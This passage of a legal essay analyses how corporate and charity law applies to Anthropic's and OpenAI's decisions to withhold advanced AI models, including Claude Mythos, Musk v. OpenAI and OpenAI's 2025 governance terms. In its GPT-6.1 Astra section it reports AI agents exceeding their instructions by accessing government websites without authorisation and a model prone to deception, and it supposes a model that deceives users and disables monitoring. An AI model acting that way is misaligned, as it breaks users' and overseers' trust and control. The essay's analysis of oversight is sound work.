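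Anthropic's share offering documents further complicate the charge that it used fear to sell itself. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, so as to look like a normal company. A company that sold itself through fear might be expected to emphasize the danger when investors were reading most closely. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needed a second kind of prospectus. The statement required by section 366 could partly serve that purpose if the board chose to report on the harms to the public from Mythos as well as its achievements.

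The charge of favouritism fits the first few months better than the later ones. Amazon and Google were launch partners and major investors in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sold access to its models through their cloud services. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early use of Mythos Preview could have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. If Anthropic had been an English charity, its trustees would have had to show that they chose these firms because of the people the firms protect, not because of the firms' connections.

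Anthropic can make a good case that its restricted release of Claude Mythos benefited the public. It chose companies whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers, and repairs to that software reach people who have never heard of Mythos. English judges accepted similar indirect benefits from law reports and a private hospital. The second group of partners was broader, and from October other security teams could apply. But they had to wait until six months after the first partners got the model, which was about half of the head start Anthropic itself had forecast.

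The programmes also lack some of the features that made the scheme for biological data answerable to outsiders. Anthropic owns the model and selects its users, and its announcements give no figures for refusals and describe no appeal process. Anthropic itself raised the possibility of an independent body in April. In June it objected when the government cut off access without a transparent process or a detailed explanation, and a firm that Anthropic rejects might fairly ask it for both.

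The broadest criticism concerns power. When Anthropic withholds a model from the public, it keeps its own access. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless this plan succeeds. The restriction can therefore widen the gap between Anthropic's capabilities and everyone else's, even if the company doesn't intend this.

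Critics can also object to Anthropic building models like Mythos at all. If the company is speeding up a dangerous race, withholding Mythos did not make up for creating it. An English charity that claimed credit for averting a danger it had created would face the same objection. Anthropic has publicly answered that such models were coming anyway, and that defenders are safer if a careful developer builds them first and gives defenders time to prepare. It also says that slowing down works only if the whole industry does it.

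This answer is plausible for Mythos Preview if other developers were only months behind. It is weaker as a general defence, because every company in a race can say the same about its rivals, and each new Anthropic model gives its competitors a reason to hurry. The Upper Tribunal rejected a similar excuse from private schools. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly, and wondered whether competition from less restricted Chinese models would lead companies to loosen their own restrictions.

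### How a stockholder might sue

If a fund with $2 million of shares sued over Anthropic's next decision to withhold a model, it could argue that the directors had sacrificed too much profit. The fund would almost certainly lose if the board had seen test results like those for Mythos Preview, because preventing severe attacks fits both the statutory definition of a benefit and the word "responsible" in the charter. The board could also argue that a disaster caused by Anthropic's product would hurt stockholders.

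A fund might instead complain that the board withheld too much and left hospitals and small firms exposed. The board has to consider these organizations because the company's conduct materially affects them. The fund would have its best chance if the directors never did so. If the minutes recorded the danger of release in detail but contained nothing about defenders without access, the fund could argue that the decision was not informed. If the directors had discussed those defenders and still chose to give access to a small group, the court would be very unlikely to substitute a larger one.

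The choice of partners could cause the board more trouble. Owning shares does not by itself disqualify founders. But a director who also had a stake in a security company that received early access might not count as disinterested, in which case the lenient standard would no longer protect that director's vote. Anthropic could avoid this by excluding directors with such ties from decisions about who gets a model.

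None of these plaintiffs could ask the court to decide whether withholding the model was the best way to benefit humanity. If the testers had disagreed about the danger, and the directors had heard both sides and released the model with reasonable safeguards, the statute would probably have protected that decision too.

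## OpenAI's charitable mission and its decisions not to release

OpenAI's main business, like Anthropic, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, but a charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors. No other leading AI developer is controlled by a charity. OpenAI's decision to withhold a model may have to serve the charity's purposes as well as satisfy the balancing duty, and two state attorneys general can ask whether it does.

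### What the founders promised

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and attached a copy to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's attorney general. Under the certificate, the charity's specific purpose is to fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. The certificate adds that the technology will benefit the public and that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open sourcing something means publishing it so that anyone can use, study and alter it.

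The promise to open source left the board much discretion. "Seek to" requires an effort rather than a result, and "when applicable" does not specify the conditions or who judges them. "Technology" could mean a programming tool rather than the most capable model. The board could plausibly claim to have kept the promise if it published some code and a few small models and withheld the rest, but not if it never considered publishing anything, since it would then have made no effort to open source.

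The words "when applicable" do not qualify the promise that the technology will benefit the public, and distribution is part of the stated purpose. The certificate therefore supports the complaint that the public receives nothing more strongly than the complaint that nobody can download the model weights, since people can benefit from a model they use through a website. The certificate also irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to its purposes and forbids private gain, so directors who kept a model secret to enrich investors could not rely on those words.

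OpenAI told California in its registration form that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way" and to spread AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible. These are statements of hope, but they are some evidence of what officials and donors expected. OpenAI also described itself as a scientific research organisation, so the tax rules on publishing research were relevant to it.

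In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) describe openness as one of OpenAI's two founding commitments, under which others could freely use its models, code and research, but the certificate of incorporation commits OpenAI to less than that.

The founders also expected to share less over time. In January 2016 one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the others that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they came closer to building AI. He feared that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, not that OpenAI had to share its science. He still considered openness the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk, another founder, replied "Yup". OpenAI published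 the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it.

The emails weaken any claim that OpenAI deceived Musk about secrecy. They are less useful against an attorney general, who acts for a public that had not seen them. A court might use them to interpret "when applicable", but a charity's purposes come from its governing documents, which a private understanding between founders cannot change.

OpenAI made the same point publicly in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, so anyone who donated after that had notice of it. The Charter said that OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing research on safety and policy would become more important.

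By 2025 the mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology and does not mention open source. A critic could argue that the 2015 certificate's wording still binds gifts made under it, because the certificate dedicated OpenAI's property irrevocably. Even if that argument succeeded, the critic would have to show that open sourcing a particular model was "applicable".

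### GPT-2 and the move to paid access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the complete model in November. OpenAI reported at that point that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

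The lack of evidence may mean that the fear was exaggerated or that machine-written text was hard to detect. Either way, a charity could defend the restriction fairly easily. OpenAI announced what it was withholding and why, used each stage to look for harm, and ended the restriction within nine months. The public had to wait for the model, but it had few practical uses.

OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently in 2020. Murray and Andhov recount that people had to pay to use it and that its inner workings remained secret. The year before, OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary in which investors could earn up to 100 times their initial investment. Secrecy now protected OpenAI's income as well as the public, so it became harder to tell which reason had led OpenAI to choose it.

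Paying customers did benefit from GPT-3, and OpenAI has continued to open source some of its work. In August 2025, for example, it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. A board defending itself under the 2015 wording would cite releases like these. Its critics would reply that OpenAI nearly always decided that open sourcing was not applicable to its best models, and that a case-by-case judgment that always has the same result may be a policy.

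### Who can enforce a charity's purposes

A charity has no owners to object when its board neglects its purposes. Under OpenAI's early bylaws, the directors were the only members, and only members could elect and remove directors.

The state attorney general fills this gap. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, where the attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, including those of out-of-state nonprofits with assets there.

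The beneficiaries cannot make an attorney general act. If OpenAI refused a model to a hospital, the hospital could complain to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and both could decline to investigate. Attorneys general are elected and have other interests to consider. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, for example, begins with several paragraphs about the jobs, tax revenue and economic activity the company brings to the state.

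Donors normally give up control of their money and cannot sue just because a charity disappoints them. A donor has a better chance of suing successfully if the gift was for a specific purpose, so that the charity holds the money on trust for that purpose, or if the donor kept a contractual right. So the terms of Musk's gifts mattered a great deal when he sued.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left the board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued in a federal court in California, accusing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the court would have had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a trust,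 and then whether Altman and Brockman had violated it.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was no trust to enforce because Musk had given the money without conditions. They also said that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm and sued only after starting a rival company, xAI.

Secrecy was a secondary part of Musk's case against OpenAI. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), his lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, and had enriched investors and insiders instead. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. That comparison is about who profits from a charity's assets. Withholding a dangerous model would raise a different complaint, that the public has no access to those assets.

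The remedies Musk sought also would not have required OpenAI to publish a model. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the charity, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit structure dismantled.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The time limit for breach of charitable trust was three years. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the judge had twice refused to decide herself whether he had sued in time, because the sides disagreed about the facts. Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he was unaware of it, until the 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that his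 direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the verdict substantive rather than technical, and it was substantive in that the jury made a finding about what Musk knew and when. The jury did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. Neither the jury nor any court has decided whether keeping models closed is consistent with OpenAI's mission.

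Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Murray and Andhov expected an appeal court to consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

The time limit that defeated Musk's suit could also defeat a donor's complaint about secrecy. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 without publishing the model in 2020, more than three years before Musk sued, so a complaint about that secrecy alone would have faced the same problem. A donor might argue that each new decision to withhold a model is a fresh breach with its own time limit, but the jury did not have to consider this. Murray and Andhov concluded that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold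 a nonprofit to its rules.

### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general had more influence than Musk did. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of its business and give the charity shares in return. The charity would have used its new wealth for separate projects, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Opponents asked both attorneys general to intervene, arguing in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that the plan would violate the charity's certificate and leave the attorneys general unable to protect its beneficiaries.

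In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the idea of ending the charity's control of its business. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that the charity would continue to control the business, which would become a public benefit corporation with the same mission.

Not For Private Gain objected that the new corporation's directors would have no duty to put the mission first unless its certificate of incorporation said so. By default, they would have to balance the mission against profit.

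The attorneys general dealt with part of this objection. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed on 27 October requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and says they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware announced the same condition the next day. The directors can still balance the mission against profit on everything else, such as prices.

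This rule is stricter than the one for Anthropic's directors, who may weigh lost income when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. But it does not require OpenAI's directors to put safety above every other good. The mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, so they must also consider the medical research that a withheld model would have made possible. If hospitals would have bought the model, the directors must ignore the lost revenue but consider the effect on patients.

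The foundation's board appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. Board members owe duties to the charity, the mission and the public. The foundation keeps this control as long as it holds a special class of shares, and it decides whether to give them up. The foundation must tell California at least 21 days before it agrees to change the corporation's mission or reduce its own power to appoint directors.

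A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board supervises how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the corporation but may attend its board meetings and receive the same information as its directors. A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety.

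The committee can stop a release, but the terms give it no power to order one. The terms also don't require OpenAI to notify the attorneys general when it withholds a model. OpenAI must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. Officials could ask about a withheld model at those meetings, but the answer might not become public.

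Another term, which could matter more when a model is dangerous, requires the corporation to give the foundation the models, research and staff time it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation has said it will initially commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. It could therefore use a model too risky for general release to study a disease or repair hospital software, and the public would benefit from the model without having access to it.

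### Criticism of the foundation's control

Critics disagree about whether the foundation has too little power or too much. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Murray and Andhov accepted that the foundation formally controls OpenAI, but said that in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. The foundation owns 26% of the corporation, Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest.

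The board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 is the best evidence on both sides. It shows that the charity's directors were once willing to overrule the business, which Weissman overlooks. But Altman returned within five days, after employees and Microsoft objected, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Their legal power to stop the company was not much use because the staff could threaten to leave for Microsoft.

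Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School thinks the real problem is that the foundation's directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. He and Idan Reiter argue that people who guard a company's mission and can override its investors may harm the company and defeat their own purpose. The 2023 board was worried about safety, but its failed attempt to remove Altman left fewer people at OpenAI who shared that worry. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Fried did not expect the current directors to do anything drastic, partly because Altman had chosen them and nearly all also served on the corporation's board.

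Overlapping boards are a particular weakness in decisions about whether to withhold a model, because directors who have just approved a product plan for the corporation would have to judge it again for the charity. The terms require training for directors who serve on both boards. They also gave the foundation one year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the corporation's board. Two independent directors can ask difficult questions but cannot outvote the rest of the board.

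Fried also thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if those terms made it harder to sell shares to the public. California's agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, which gives its attorney general a veto. But the public is not a party to the agreement and could not prevent the two sides from changing it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*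 that the model had also failed tests of honesty. Jackson (2026) added in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do.

The previous week, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

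By contrast, OpenAI had prepared to release an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards, even though it rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" abilities in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The two decisions are consistent if the dangers were different. The main danger from GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills was that someone would misuse them, and a developer can reduce that danger by blocking some requests and checking its users. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to do what its users wanted. Giving it only to trusted hospitals would not have solved that problem, because a well-meaning hospital could still have suffered if the model deceived its staff. Vetted access was therefore a poor alternative to withholding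 the whole model, and the case for withholding it was stronger than usual.

The public also lost fairly little, because people could still use OpenAI's existing models and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but in legal terms the decision looks like a short delay in giving the public better technology.

On 18 November OpenAI described its stricter procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before staff may use it and another before customers may. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, written arguments supported by evidence that a system is safe enough. It acknowledged that the stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

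These procedures would help OpenAI defend a decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra, since directors could show what evidence they had. They would help less in judging whether OpenAI withholds too much. A safety case is an argument that going ahead is acceptable, and it does not by itself measure what people lose while they wait. Directors who must consider only the mission would need a record of both the safety case and those losses.

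The charity's role in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is also unclear. NPR attributes the decision to the company and does not mention the foundation's committee. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees the result. If the managers decided first and the committee agreed, the case does not show whether the committee would stop a release that the managers wanted.

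Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for it. The foundation's role only partly resolves this objection. Its directors owe a duty to the public, but the public did not choose and cannot remove them. The attorneys general are accountable to voters in their own states but do not approve each model. If the law required a public body to review major releases, OpenAI's good conduct in September would matter less.

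### When the duty might require withholding

The terms authorize the committee to halt a release but do not require it to. An obligation to withhold a model would have to come from the directors' duties to the mission, which could probably create one in some circumstances.

Suppose OpenAI's testers found that a new model regularly deceived its users and disabled monitoring, that no available safeguard prevented this, and that delaying the model would deprive the public of little. If the corporation's directors released it anyway to raise revenue before selling shares, they would be considering an interest that the terms require them to ignore. An attorney general could argue that the corporation had broken its certificate and that the foundation's directors had failed in their duty by not stopping the release.

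As with Anthropic's board, the case would be much weaker if the experts disagreed and the directors had heard both sides. GPT-6 Astra shows that a "Critical" rating does not by itself make release a breach, because OpenAI's policy allows release if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Directors would be most legally exposed if they ignored a test they had adopted themselves. Had OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra in October without improving it, an attorney general could fairly have asked why the company was not following its own standard.

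Enforcement might also come too late. The 21 days' notice applies to changes in control and mission, not to new models. An attorney general who learned about a dangerous release from the news could ask a court to order OpenAI to switch the model off, which would work if it runs on OpenAI's computers. If OpenAI had published the weights, a court could not reverse the release, though it could still punish OpenAI for it.

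In its Charter, OpenAI also made a more unusual promise to stop competing with another project, and to assist it, if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. Keeping this promise could require OpenAI to withhold a model or never build it. Not For Private Gain counted the promise among the safeguards at stake in the restructuring. The attorneys general had OpenAI agree to publish the Charter and use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. But OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival met the conditions, and a court would be reluctant to make that decision for it.

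### When the duty might require release

A duty to release a particular model is much harder to find. The 2015 certificate required OpenAI only to seek to open source technology when applicable. The current mission does not specify how humanity should benefit. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI also considers the mission fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve it. A board can therefore nearly always point to another way of serving the public, such as selling limited access, publishing safety research or giving grants.

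The argument for release is strongest when OpenAI has no safety reason to withhold a model. If OpenAI gave one investor exclusive use of a harmless model that translates medical advice, the decision would be commercial, so the directors could not rely on the special rule for safety issues. They could still balance the mission against profit, but the foundation's directors would have to explain how the exclusive deal served humanity. A court that found a breach would be more likely to cancel the deal or order the board to reconsider than to order OpenAI to publish the model.

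A long pattern of secrecy would be more serious than any single refusal to release a model. If OpenAI stopped offering its best models to anyone and used them only to run profitable businesses, the public would get little beyond the foundation's grants. Those grants could be very large, since the Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that the foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion. But a charity formed to ensure that AGI benefits humanity would look much like an ordinary investor that gives money away, which is close to what opponents of the December 2024 plan feared.

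The duty could more easily require some form of access in an emergency. During a deadly epidemic, OpenAI might have a model that could speed up the search for a treatment but could also help someone create a pathogen. The directors would have good reason to keep it from the general public, but almost no reason to refuse access to a capable public health agency if OpenAI could run the model on its own computers and monitor the agency's use.

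In that situation the foundation, unlike the agency, would have a contractual right to demand the model for its own work on disease. The corporation would have to provide it if the foundation's board considered the request reasonable, though the safety committee could still insist on precautions. But if the foundation's directors never made the request, only an attorney general would be in a good position to ask them why.
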